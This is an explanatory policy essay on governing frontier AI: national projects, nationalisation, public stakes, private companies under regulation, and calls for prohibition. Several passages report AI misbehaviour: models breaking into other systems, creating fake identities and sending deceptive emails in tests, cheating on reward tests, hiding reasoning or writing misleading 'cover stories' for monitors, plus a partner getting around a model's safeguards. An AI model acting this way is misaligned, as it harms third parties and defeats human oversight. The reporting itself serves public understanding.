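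Aschenbrenner also thinks only a government could slow development at the right moment. He imagines a year in which AI systems rapidly improve their successors, safety tests give ambiguous results, and a three-month delay might prevent a disaster. A company that stopped would have to trust its competitors to stop too, whereas a single government project could "spend some of our lead" on safety. He expects ordinary regulation to be too slow when the situation changes every week.

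The Harrises likewise want a power to halt a project after a serious security breach, or if the system appears uncontrollable or oversight appears to be failing. But they and Aschenbrenner also want the United States to beat China. The Harrises would have American agencies actively delay Chinese AI work, and accept that this could escalate into conflict. Officials who believe they are in such a contest may be reluctant to pause, so one project might not go more slowly than several.

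Congress could enact Amodei's proposed waiting period for the companies without the government owning a share in any of them.

### Plans for a national project

Aschenbrenner expected the companies to merge "voluntarily" under pressure from Washington. They would form a joint venture with cloud providers and the government, and its relationship with the Pentagon would resemble Boeing's. A few hundred researchers would move to a secure site, and Congress would provide trillions of dollars for chips and electricity. Once the most dangerous period had passed, the companies could sell civilian products, as Boeing sold airliners after building bombers.

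Aschenbrenner meant this mainly as a prediction, and expected the project to be under way sometime between late 2026 and 2028. By December 2026 the government was testing models and delaying their release, but the companies had not merged and Congress had not funded a project. He also wrote that he was "not confident" that a government project would be competent, but that the alternative looked worse.

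The idea reached Congress in November 2024 through the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a bipartisan body that advises lawmakers. The first of its 32 recommendations was a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire artificial general intelligence, MeriTalk reported. Tong reported in *US government commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI initiative* that the commission stressed partnerships between government and business but gave no specific investment plan. When Axios (2025) interviewed two commissioners a few months later, the administration and Congress still preferred light regulation. The journalist Garrison Lovely argued in The Obsolete Newsletter that the commission had "threadbare evidence" for its claim of a race with China. Aschenbrenner's proposal depends less on that claim, because he would also want a project to keep executives from holding the power.

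The Harrises offer the most developed plan, and in it the government does not run the research. Most of the energy, defence and security specialists they interviewed, including some inside government, doubted that officials could operate such a project day to day. They propose the following division of work:

- **Ownership and management.** The Department of Energy would supervise a public-private partnership, because it already runs supercomputers and has experience with security and nuclear non-proliferation. AI companies would build the models.
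- **Funding.** Investors would keep some of the profits from models that the project could safely sell. The government would pay for security, for research on controlling AI and for oversight. Congress would provide money that does not expire at the end of each year.
- **Security.** The project would build new data centres far from cities, because the teams studying the question doubt that anyone can upgrade existing ones sufficiently. Cleared contractors would staff them, and an offensive counterintelligence unit would look for spies.
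- **Command.** Several people would have to approve major decisions, as with nuclear weapons. Overseers could speak directly to researchers, since the Harrises say that some companies filter what officials hear.

The funding plan reflects how expensive the work has become. The Harrises expected the largest cloud companies to spend $300 billion on infrastructure in 2025, almost a fifth of the federal spending that Congress sets each year. In October 2026, Fortune reported plans for Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta that total about $740 billion for 2026. To pay for all of this, a government would need to raise taxes or cut other programmes on a scale that is likely only in a crisis.

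Opponents say a national project would also be worse at research. In R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Adam Thierer describes markets as a process of discovery in which many companies try ideas and most of them fail. If the government took control, officials would have to choose which companies and technical approaches to support, and he expects progress to stall.

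Supporters who mainly fear loss of control may accept slower progress, or even want it. Slower progress is a serious problem for Aschenbrenner and the commission, who want a project partly to win. The Harrises take this problem seriously enough to leave research to the companies. But once the companies keep their staff, investors and research methods, the plan looks more like strict supervision of a private industry than government control.

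### Taking over the companies

Others want the government to own the companies outright. In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, the journalist Ackerman (2026) calls AI a weapon of mass destruction that society cannot leave to "oligarchs". He cites Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger, who puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%. Ackerman argues that outsiders cannot tell whether the companies are building something that deadly or exaggerating to raise money.

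Ackerman also attacks Anthropic's draft federal bill, under which regulators could block a model that threatened more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. He calls this permission to kill up to 50 people. That is unfair, since a threshold for blocking a product in advance does not make smaller harms legal, but he is right that a developer should not choose the threshold. His distrust of wealthy owners would justify taking power from them, but it does not show that the current administration would use that power better.

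Taimur Baig, chief economist of the Singaporean bank DBS, and Anthony Annett, formerly of the International Monetary Fund, made an economic case for government control in May 2026. DBS's podcast *Kopi Time E178* lists their arguments as public safety, strategic importance, fair distribution and a "common imperative". They argue that the public should share the returns because public money paid for decades of the underlying research and the public's data trained the models. Khanna replies that only the makers of the most capable models pose the dangers they describe, so nationalising chip factories and the thousands of firms that build applications would stifle competition for little gain in safety. Even for the top companies, he expects nationalisation to produce AI that is safer but also slower and less capable.

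In March 2026 Altman said it "might be better if building AGI were a government project", according to Slashdot's *AI CEOs Worry the Government Will Nationalize AI*. Cassel's *Sam Altman wonders* reports that he did not seem to think this likely and stressed a close partnership instead. A few months earlier he had suggested that governments build and own AI infrastructure and keep the gains, at a time when investors doubted that OpenAI could pay for its own plans (Free Malaysia Today's *OpenAI boss calls on governments to build AI infrastructure* (2025)). His remark is evidence that a leading developer takes the argument for government control seriously, but he also has a commercial reason to want public investment.

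A takeover would be expensive because the Constitution requires the government to pay fair value for property it takes. By June 2026, investors valued OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX together at nearly $4 trillion (Daily Maverick, *Crossed Wires*, 2026). *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (Schneier and Sanders, 2026) proposes avoiding this cost by waiting for the companies to fail. The companies' research arms would then become national laboratories, and local or regional public utilities would run the data centres. That failure has not happened, since investors were still buying Anthropic's shares in November.

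Schneier and Nathan Sanders, a data scientist, would also put researchers on civil service pay and let anyone who objects leave. That could defeat the purpose of taking over a company, because the government can buy its shares, computers and models but cannot make its staff stay. Schneier and Sanders themselves say that a model loses its value within months as newer ones appear, so a seized company that lost its researchers would soon own an outdated model. Lockwood argues in *The National Security Case for Public AI*, which comments on a Vanderbilt University proposal for public AI, that the government cannot simply "invest" away its shortage of skilled people.

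Security rules would make hiring harder. The Harrises say that a large fraction of researchers at American frontier companies are Chinese nationals, many of whom would probably fail strict vetting. Aschenbrenner expects constant monitoring and "reduced freedom to leave", which would put off other researchers. Hiring would be less of a problem if AI took over most research, because the project would need few people. But the Harrises warn that a handful of people, or even one, could then control the whole project.

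### Stakes, golden shares and public funds

Milder proposals would leave the companies in private hands and give the public a financial claim on them, or a narrow veto.

| Form | What the government gets | What it could decide |
|---|---|---|
| Non-voting shares or warrants (rights to buy shares later at a set price) | Part of the profits or the rise in value | Nothing |
| Public wealth fund | A pool of shares that pays for public services or cash dividends | Depends on whether its shares carry votes |
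| Golden share | A veto over named decisions, such as a foreign sale | Only those decisions |
| Half the stock, with votes and board seats | Half the value and a large say in management | Potentially how the company trains and sells models |

Senator Bernie Sanders proposes the last of these. His bill would impose a one-time tax of 50%, payable in stock, on certain AI companies and put the shares in a public fund that pays dividends to citizens. According to Dolan in *Automatic for the people?*, Trump said in June 2026 that he was also considering public stakes and that he and Sanders were not far apart on the economics. The government already had a model in its 10% stake in the chipmaker Intel, and that stake had grown from $10 billion to $50 billion in under a year. It also holds a golden share in U.S. Steel, obtained in 2025 as a condition of the company's sale to a Japanese rival. In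 Techdirt's *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism Wants To Nationalize* (2026), Mike Masnick mocks Republicans for embracing state ownership after years of calling Democrats socialists.

The companies have encouraged the milder versions. Altman suggested giving the government 5% of OpenAI, and OpenAI proposed a Public Wealth Fund in April 2026, six months after Anthropic endorsed similar ideas, according to Blueprint for Free Speech's *How public good can trump private profit*. In Britain, the Labour MP Byrne calls for a National AI Dividend Fund in *A Piece of the Machine* (2026).

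Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, calls a small public stake "political insurance" that may cost a company less than strict regulation or a forced breakup. But a government that profits from a company's growth has a reason not to investigate it, make it pay for harm or delay its products. Kalash would reduce this conflict of interest by putting the shares in a separate fund with few or no voting rights and barring officials from using them to influence a model's output. Thierer rejects even these "soft" forms of public ownership and prefers broad taxes and general rules.

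Kalash's protections remove the government's control, so a stake that meets them would let the government share out the wealth from AI but not decide whether anyone builds superintelligence or how it behaves. Sanders's version would give the public more say, but it would also give whoever appoints the fund's directors a new way to interfere politically. Sanders and Schneier (2026), in *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good*, share the senator's worry about billionaires deciding the future but think there are better ways to reach his goals than taking shares in companies. They favour public rules like those that already govern airlines and drug companies, which would bind a company whoever owned it.

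## The case for private companies under public law

Supporters of private development want the government to treat frontier AI companies as it treats airlines and drug companies, which it regulates but does not own. They disagree about how many new rules this would take. Some think markets, courts and existing law are enough. Others want Congress to require safety tests and let the government stop a dangerous model. Amodei, the most prominent of this second group, runs a company that such a law would bind.

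### Why divide the power

The best argument for private development is that it lets several organisations refuse one another. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026), worries that AI will soon be too capable for society to entrust fully to either governments or companies, so he wants checks on both. If drones replace soldiers, as he fears, nobody in the army could refuse an unlawful order. If the government also owned the only frontier model, no supplier could refuse it either. In a 2026 essay, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel likewise treated private values as a check on the state.

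Private ownership could also help citizens defend themselves against the government. Amodei proposes that anyone facing adverse government action, such as a regulatory case, should have access to AI at least as capable as the government's. That right would offer little protection if the government owned every strong model and chose which one the defence could use.

Amodei accepts that companies can abuse power too, and cites the East India Company, which took on many of the functions of a state. He wants AI companies to divide power internally. One example he gives is Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body meant to hold the company to its mission. But the trust already existed when Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause, so having one doesn't guarantee that a company will keep an expensive promise.

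Having several companies provides several checks only if they make separate decisions. By May 2026, eight companies had accepted the Pentagon's "lawful operational use" wording. The argument also assumes that no company becomes more powerful than the state that regulates it. Officials could also use a power to stop dangerous models against a company that had only refused a request. Supporters therefore need a law that lets officials stop dangerous models without letting them punish companies for disobedience.

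The philosopher Nick Bostrom made a different case for private ownership in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025). He proposes that one or more private corporations build advanced AI under government rules, and that investors worldwide be able to buy their shares. People in many countries would then have a stake in the gains, which a national project would not give them. Bostrom also considers the model more practical than a new international institution, especially if advanced AI arrives soon, because corporations, stock markets and property law already exist.

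Anthropic's listing on 19 November 2026 is a small step in this direction. But people with no savings cannot buy shares, and small shareholders have little say in how a company behaves. Foreign shareholders would also depend on the country where the company is based. Under the American restrictions of June 2026, a foreign investor could have owned part of Anthropic and still been unable to use its best models.

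### Markets, courts and existing law

Thierer, the R Street Institute analyst who opposes nationalisation, also objects to the Trump administration's lighter approach. In August he said the administration's private arrangement with the leading laboratories would be "far more arbitrary and burdensome" than anything under President Biden (Nolan, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, 2026). The White House adviser David Sacks called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that the rules would serve the companies they are supposed to restrain (Axios, *AI leaders beg*, 2026).

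*America doesn’t need Dario Amodei’s permission to build* (2026), an opinion article on the conservative site Blaze Media, makes the market argument that large companies can afford to comply with complicated rules and can influence how officials write them, while new competitors cannot. It notes that in 2019, when Amodei was research director at OpenAI, the company withheld the full version of its GPT-2 model for fear of fake news and spam. The article says that model now looks primitive, and it calls for evidence before anyone restricts an industry because of another warning.

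Amodei accepts part of this argument. He says regulators often lack the information to make good decisions. He also says Anthropic learned from its own safety policy that requirements it wrote in advance can take up most of its effort while unforeseen risks go unaddressed, so in 2025 he supported only transparency laws. He changed his mind in 2026 because he thought the risks had become definite enough to regulate, especially after Anthropic's Mythos models proved very good at finding software flaws.

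Existing law covers a lot. People harmed by a product can sue its maker, and prosecutors can charge anyone who uses AI to break into a computer. The June executive order told the attorney general to prioritize such prosecutions, according to the White House text. But that instruction targets criminals who use AI as a tool. It fits poorly when a model breaks into a system that nobody told it to attack, because prosecutors usually have to prove that a person intended the crime.

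Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta have all disclosed that models got into other companies' systems during tests. Nolan also reports that Britain's AI Security Institute counted 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations in its tests of two models, 17 of them by Mythos 5. The models created fake identities and sent deceptive emails. The institute had deliberately given them internet access and switched off some safeguards, so the count does not show how often the models would do this in ordinary use.

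A lawsuit can compensate the victim of a break-in and make the next company more careful. It works less well for the largest dangers, because it comes after the harm and no company could pay for a catastrophe. Market competition is also limited, because customers reward a company for a safer product only if they can see the difference, and they bear little of the risk that a model poses to everyone else.

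### What the laboratories' leaders propose

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei proposes regulating frontier AI as the Federal Aviation Administration regulates aircraft. Any model above a threshold of computing power would undergo mandatory tests for four dangers:

- cyberattack;
- biological weapons;
- loss of control;
- automated research that could speed up the other three.

A government agency could run the tests, or private organisations could run them under government licence and inspection. The government could then block a model that posed unacceptable risks, or withdraw one already on sale. Amodei would limit this power to the four dangers and add protections against political favouritism. He also expects that stricter rules will be necessary if AI comes to resemble nuclear material more than aircraft.

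By September he thought testing before release was not enough. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* he proposed that outside evaluators work inside the companies, that democratic governments and industry jointly govern the pace of development, and that the United States seek safety agreements with China while keeping its export controls. Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis, the chair of Google DeepMind, agreed with his call for a slower pace, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026).

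More than 1,100 employees of AI companies had made a related request in July. Their open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research.

Amodei turned his September plan into five principles for legislation on 30 November. The Greek technology site InfoCom gives one of the fullest summaries in *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026):

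1. Companies would assess the risks of training a model and using it internally, as well as the risks of releasing it.
2. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would carry out mandatory tests.
3. Evaluators with the same access as employees would work inside the companies.
4. A company would wait 60 to 90 days before using a more capable new model to improve its successors.
5. The government could block training or deployment if a model's abilities passed set limits without matching progress in safeguards.

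The first, fourth and fifth principles extend the law to what happens inside a company before it sells anything. An aviation-style test before release would miss a dangerous model that a company used only for its own research.

Amodei compares the waiting period to a control rod, which keeps a nuclear reaction from running away. The wait would give people time to study a new model before it helps build the next one. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Anthropic now waits 14 days voluntarily, except for safety work, and a qualified agency could extend the legally required period. Anthropic's voluntary wait is less than a quarter of the shortest one it wants Congress to require.

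Competition explains much of that difference. Amodei says the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so a company that waited 90 days alone could lose its whole lead. A law would make its American competitors wait too, but not Chinese companies, which he says are no more than 6 to 12 months behind in most cases. If each wait delayed American progress by its full length and China did not slow down, that lead would be gone after two to six generations of models. The actual loss would be smaller, because other work continues during a wait. Amodei also wants to slow China by blocking exports of chips and chipmaking equipment and cutting off its remote access to data centres.

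Altman and Brockman published their own proposal, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, the same day. They call for limits on how far AI may exceed human ability, and developers could raise these limits as safety techniques improve. A company would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each limit. For the first limit, they would focus on whether people can still monitor what a model is doing. They write that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control of the future.

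OpenAI would measure progress mainly by perplexity, which is lower when a model better predicts the next piece of text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested this eight days earlier, but he did not specify the safety milestone or who would verify it, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026). Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published his company's own figures on 4 December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, he argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and that companies could easily manipulate it. He also worried that limiting perplexity would push companies toward training methods it does not capture.

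The two companies differ more on enforcement than on the need for limits. Amodei wants a law and a regulator. Altman and Brockman want common standards that every laboratory accepts, and their November text gives the government no role. OpenAI is not opposed to legislation, however. In June it published a blueprint for a federal framework that would build on state laws (Khan, 2026, *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*). But without a law, one company that ignored the limits could gain an advantage over the others. Competitors who agree to restrict their products may also violate antitrust law, which a statute could override.

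OpenAI's proposal is clearer about the burden of proof than Amodei's first one. OpenAI would require the developer to show that its safeguards are sufficient, while Amodei's aviation model would let the government block a release after concluding that the risk was unacceptable. Safety tests often give ambiguous results, as Anthropic admitted when it rewrote its own policy, and an ambiguous result would block a release under OpenAI's rule but might not under Amodei's. Amodei's fifth principle from November is closer to OpenAI's position because it would tie further progress to better safeguards.

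Critics in Congress consider these proposals too weak. Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman, responded to the September essay by demanding a ban on self-improving AI and criminal penalties for companies whose systems break the law, according to The Tribune's *It doesn't go nearly far enough* (2026). Greg Casar, the House sponsor of Senator Sanders's bill against superintelligence, responded to the next proposal by saying that Congress "must ban AI too powerful for humans to control", Common Dreams reported.

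### What the government can already do

The case for private ownership depends on whether a government can steer companies it does not own. The United States has tried several methods.

| Instrument | What it compels | Who enforces it | Use on AI companies by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Production Act | Priority for orders the president considers necessary for national defence | Federal agencies, with fines or prison for wilful violations | Reporting rules under Biden; an unfulfilled threat against Anthropic |
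| Executive Order 14409 | Nothing; companies may submit models for review | Nobody | Voluntary reviews before release |
| Export controls | A licence before foreigners can have access | The Commerce Department | Forced two Anthropic models off the market for almost three weeks |
| White House accord | Nothing in law | Nobody | Promises of audits, with deadlines |
| Super Intelligence Force | Nothing so far | Officials could use the powers of their own agencies | Warnings, meetings and a planned reporting system |

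Congress passed the **Defense Production Act** in 1950, during the Korean War, to make industry serve military needs. In 2023 President Biden used it to require developers to report on their largest models, a rule that Trump revoked in January 2025. Hegseth later threatened to use it to get Claude on terms that Anthropic did not offer. The law clearly gives the government priority in buying what a company already sells, but no court has tested whether it can force a company to sell on new terms. Because the law is designed mainly to make companies supply things, it is also a poor tool for stopping a dangerous model.

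**Voluntary reviews.** The 30-day limit in the June order fell between the 90 days in an earlier draft and the 14 that some in the industry wanted, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR. The framework officials presented to companies in August reportedly covers only closed models that are among the most capable and pose a national security risk. Nolan's source said that nobody had clearly defined the capability or risk conditions.

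The framework reportedly also limits employees' use of a company's model while officials review it. That would give the government some influence over internal use, which most earlier proposals overlooked. But the framework doesn't appear to cover models with published weights, including the Chinese ones that worry US officials most.

**Export controls.** The Commerce Department's order to Anthropic on 12 June was legally binding. It was an "is-informed" letter, which tells one company that it now needs a licence for particular exports. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's analysis, calls it unprecedented to apply export controls to AI models and to the service of providing access to them.

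The government issued the order after a partner, which CNN identified as Amazon, found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026) reported that Anthropic disputed how serious the flaw was. Fortune (2026) reported that the order covered even Anthropic's non-citizen employees. Anthropic said it shut out every customer because it could not reliably check users' nationalities as they logged in.

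On 26 June the government let Anthropic supply Mythos 5 to some trusted American organisations, and on 30 June it withdrew the controls. In return, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity, and work with officials on standards and releases for "Mythos, Fable and future models", according to *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times. Without buying any shares in Anthropic, the government had stopped its best products and gained a say in its later ones within 18 days.

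However, export controls are badly suited to this job. They regulate access by foreigners, so a company that could check nationality might keep selling a dangerous model to Americans. They also do not directly forbid training, although barring non-citizen researchers from a model could severely disrupt a laboratory's work.

**The accord.** On 29 September the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, and OpenAI's president, Brockman, signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised four layers of control, which Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes:

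1. Internal controls on a model's abilities and alignment during training and deployment, including steps to stop it from hacking other systems.
2. An internal team to check that those controls work.
3. An independent outside auditor.
4. An independent committee of the board to receive the reports and make sure the company fixes problems.

Trump called the accord "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord includes no penalties and does not specify who chooses the auditors or what standards they apply, according to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026). It leaves open whether the government will later turn the promises into law.

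Trump announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force in early October and put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge. It is meant to consult consumers, religious organisations and operators of critical infrastructure as well as AI companies, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026).

The charter that the task force adopted on 15 October gave it 120 days, until 12 February 2027, to decide how the government should handle the technology. The task force commissioned a report from the president's science advisers on cybersecurity, biological risks and control of models, but did not discuss any new laws or rules. Its first case involved an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

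The task force's leaders warned companies that they would not tolerate late reports of incidents or inadequate corrections, but did not say what the penalty would be. Emil Michael, one of its vice chairs, is building its system for reporting incidents. He also wrote the memorandum that called Anthropic a national security risk, so a company may hesitate to report its failures to him.

On 3 December, officials and the signatories agreed on deadlines for carrying out the accord. The companies will form their internal teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. By 31 January, they will set minimum standards for internal controls and aim to have board committees review their compliance, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), a Reuters report. These deadlines make the accord easier to check, but the companies hire the auditors themselves,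 and the published commitments leave each company to write its own standards.

These attempts show that the government can delay or stop a release, at least by a company with American customers and staff. They provide much less evidence that it can direct how a company trains a model, and training is where the greatest dangers of superintelligence would arise. None of the measures it has used so far gives it a clear legal power to do that.

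### Capture, weak promises and arbitrary power

Opponents of strict rules disagree about whom they would hurt. Trump wrote in September that strong regulation would drive the companies that asked for it "into oblivion and bankruptcy", while Sacks and the Blaze Media article warn that it would protect them. The effect depends on the rule. A licence that costs the same for everyone favours large companies, whereas a waiting period that applies only to the most powerful models mostly burdens the leading companies.

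The timing of Amodei's proposal gives critics another reason to be suspicious. Freedom Bunker notes that Google released four new Gemini models between mid-October and 18 November. Anthropic had meanwhile delayed its next model by at least six weeks, so a law that slowed everyone would have helped it keep its position. But Anthropic would also have had to obey that law, and it started to slow down without one.

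Capture could also happen through secrecy. According to Nolan's source, only a handful of companies were present when officials explained the August framework. Smaller laboratories worry that customers will prefer "government-approved" models from those companies. Publishing the rules and giving smaller companies the same chance to comment would reduce this risk.

A licensed AI auditor that depends on the developer for its income would have a reason to be lenient. Credit rating agencies had a similar incentive before the 2008 financial crisis, when they took fees from the banks whose products they rated and gave high ratings to many bad ones. The regulator could avoid this by assigning auditors and charging the companies a fee, but Amodei's first proposal leaves this open.

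Supporters of voluntary commitments can point out that companies adopt them faster than Congress passes laws. The accord's signatories agreed to form internal teams and hire auditors within about three months. But Amodei replies, according to InfoCom, that a single company breaking its promises is enough to endanger the public. He would also let people sue companies that complied with the new law.

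California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025 offers an alternative by requiring the largest developers to publish safety frameworks, follow them and report serious incidents. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for each violation. A fine of that size is small for a company with tens of billions in revenue, but a court can impose it and the company knows the rule in advance. In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report, Ziosi (2026) argues that how California carries out the law will affect AI policy elsewhere.

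In Washington, by contrast, the accord has no penalties, yet in June the government cut off a company's main products with an unpublished letter, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) points out. A company therefore cannot tell whether breaking a voluntary promise will have no consequences or shut it down. That uncertainty may make it cautious, but it also lets officials favour some companies and punish others.

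The companies objected to this more than to government tests. Altman said that extensive safety testing was "not a bad idea" but he disliked "the government picking the customers". Anthropic said that the government should be able to block unsafe releases under a process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts" (EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026)). Both companies had just lost sales because of the existing process, but their complaint would be reasonable even from someone with no financial stake.

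Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video startup, doubts that better procedure would be enough. He argues that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI with human aims but never about aligning the officials who would hold a kill switch over it. That is unfair to Amodei's earlier essay, which limits the power to four dangers and asks for protections against arbitrary decisions, though Amodei does not say what those protections would be.

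The conflicting supply-chain rulings show how much companies' protection depends on a statute's wording. A law that let officials stop "unacceptable" models without defining the term would probably protect companies as little as the broad statute that the D.C. Circuit applied. A safer law would name the dangers, require independent evidence and let a court review the order within days. The agency could still act first in an emergency, but its order would expire unless a judge confirmed it.

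### Plans in the new Congress

The FRONTIER Act is the bill in Congress closest to Amodei's first proposal. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it in July 2026. It would create an under secretary of commerce for AI security, who could license independent organisations to assess developers. Audits would depend on a company's revenue and resources. According to WLRN, the commerce secretary could suspend or restrict a company's development work if it posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", and companies that defied the order could face civil or criminal penalties.

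The FRONTIER Act would give the government a new power over AI development, but only in an emergency. The "imminent catastrophic risk" standard protects companies from arbitrary orders. It may also be too high, because officials might not be able to prove that a catastrophe was imminent until it was too late to prevent one. The break-in at Hugging Face would probably not have met the standard. Amodei's rule of comparing abilities with safeguards would allow earlier action but give officials more discretion.

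Trahan wants a civilian agency to do this work, where the public can see and question it, instead of leaving it "buried inside the national security apparatus". That would reverse the June order, which lets the director of the National Security Agency decide which models count.

The FRONTIER Act and the other bills of 2026 will lapse when the old Congress ends in early January, so their sponsors would have to introduce them again. Democratic leaders have joined calls for legislation and could push a bill through both chambers, according to *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026). Trump has dismissed calls for stronger regulation and could veto the bill, so it would need either his consent or enough Republican votes to reach two-thirds of each chamber. Republicans co-sponsored the FRONTIER Act, the AI Kill Switch Act and a planned bill on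 rogue agents, but nobody knows how many would vote to override a veto.

Amodei's proposals met a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic, according to *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026), an article in the conservative magazine National Review. He has moved closer to some of his critics on state laws. Anthropic's leaked draft bill would have overridden many of them, but his November principles would make federal law a minimum and let states go further. That may win over Democrats who want to protect California's law, but he could lose support among companies and Republicans that want a single national standard, and any bill would probably need some Republican votes.

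## The case that no company or government is qualified

The FRONTIER Act and Amodei's proposals would regulate how companies build more powerful AI, on the assumption that someone can eventually do it responsibly. Some scientists and campaigners argue that no existing institution, including elected governments, is fit to control superintelligence. Most of them want to prohibit it until that changes.

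Their case combines four claims. A person can accept any one of them without the others, and they need different kinds of support.

| Subject | Claim | What it rests on |
|---|---|---|
| Control | Nobody yet knows how to control a superintelligence, so nobody could steer one | Technical evidence |
| Legitimacy | Nobody has the right to decide for everyone | Political judgement |
| Competence | No institution has shown that it could manage the technology safely | Institutions' records, and a judgement about how much skill is enough |
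| Competition | Rivalry would corrupt even a good steward | Evidence of how developers behave, and a judgement about whether rules could change it |

### Control

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, take the most extreme view. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that building superintelligence with anything like current techniques and understanding would lead to human extinction.

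Scher, Abecassis and colleagues explain MIRI's position in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). Training sets a model's weights automatically, and nobody can reliably read a goal from them or write one into them. Models are still getting better at pursuing goals over long tasks. Current ones cheat on tests and lie to users even though their developers try to prevent it. Developers can fix such faults in a weak system after they appear, but humanity might not get a second chance with a system that could take power permanently.

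If that is right, a better steward would not help, because regulators and international bodies do not know how to align such a system either. Altman and Brockman came close to this view when they proposed limits on AI in November. They warned that even if AI were perfectly aligned, "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control", according to an Axios article that Ya Libnan reposted.

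Many developers hope that AI will solve the problem by doing alignment research itself. Scher and colleagues doubt it, because early systems may be too weak to find a solution and stronger ones may be too dangerous to trust with the work.

There is good evidence that today's methods are unreliable, but it doesn't establish that they would almost certainly fail on a superintelligence, which nobody has built. Few experts share the book's certainty. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, 38% saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, if AI came to outperform humans at every task. MIRI's policy proposal doesn't depend on the book's certainty, though, because Scher and colleagues think even a 10% chance of extinction would justify a halt.

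### What employees say about unreleased models

Some of the newest evidence about control comes from inside the leading companies. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), published by Axios on 24 November 2026, draws on more than two dozen sources. They said many employees no longer believe that the companies can safely release their strongest models, which have been difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests. As an example of the models' capability, an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians had tried to prove for more than 150 years.

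According to the sources, developers improve models through reinforcement learning, which rewards them for passing tests, and more capable models get better at earning the reward by cheating, sometimes by bypassing safety measures. The sources also said that researchers have relied on reading a model's step-by-step reasoning to catch bad behaviour, but the most advanced internal models now show less of that reasoning, and some have hidden it entirely or written a misleading "cover story" for their monitors.

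Some employees think researchers can fix the problems, and others want the companies to stop training new models. Staff have also discussed keeping the strongest models for internal use. That would stop outsiders from misusing them, but it would give a few companies exclusive use of the most capable AI. It would not solve the control problem either, since the models that broke into Hugging Face were unreleased. An Anthropic spokesperson told Axios that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might hold back even if that hurt the company. OpenAI said its new safety requirements could slow releases.

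All the employees are anonymous, as International Business Times UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* points out, so outsiders can't tell how many people "many" refers to. Amodei later confirmed part of the account when he disclosed that Anthropic had delayed releases and training. Greg Casar, the House sponsor of the bill against superintelligence, wants the employees to speak publicly, and sworn testimony would help show how common their view is. Mills also notes that no internal model yet surpasses humans in virtually every field. Her report is therefore strong evidence that insiders doubt their present methods, but only indirect evidence about superintelligence.

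### Legitimacy, competence and competition

Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit that campaigns against superintelligence, makes the argument about legitimacy. He says that nobody building these systems "has been asking humanity if this is OK". In a poll the institute commissioned, 64% of Americans thought no one should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable. Only 5% supported the status quo of unregulated development, according to Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*.

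The institute's president, Max Tegmark, concluded that 95% of Americans "don't want a race to superintelligence". The poll does not support that, because people can reject unregulated development and still want their country to win. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* cites another poll, in which 80% of voters preferred an approach that keeps humans in charge. But that option also included protections for children and privacy, so few people had a reason to reject it.

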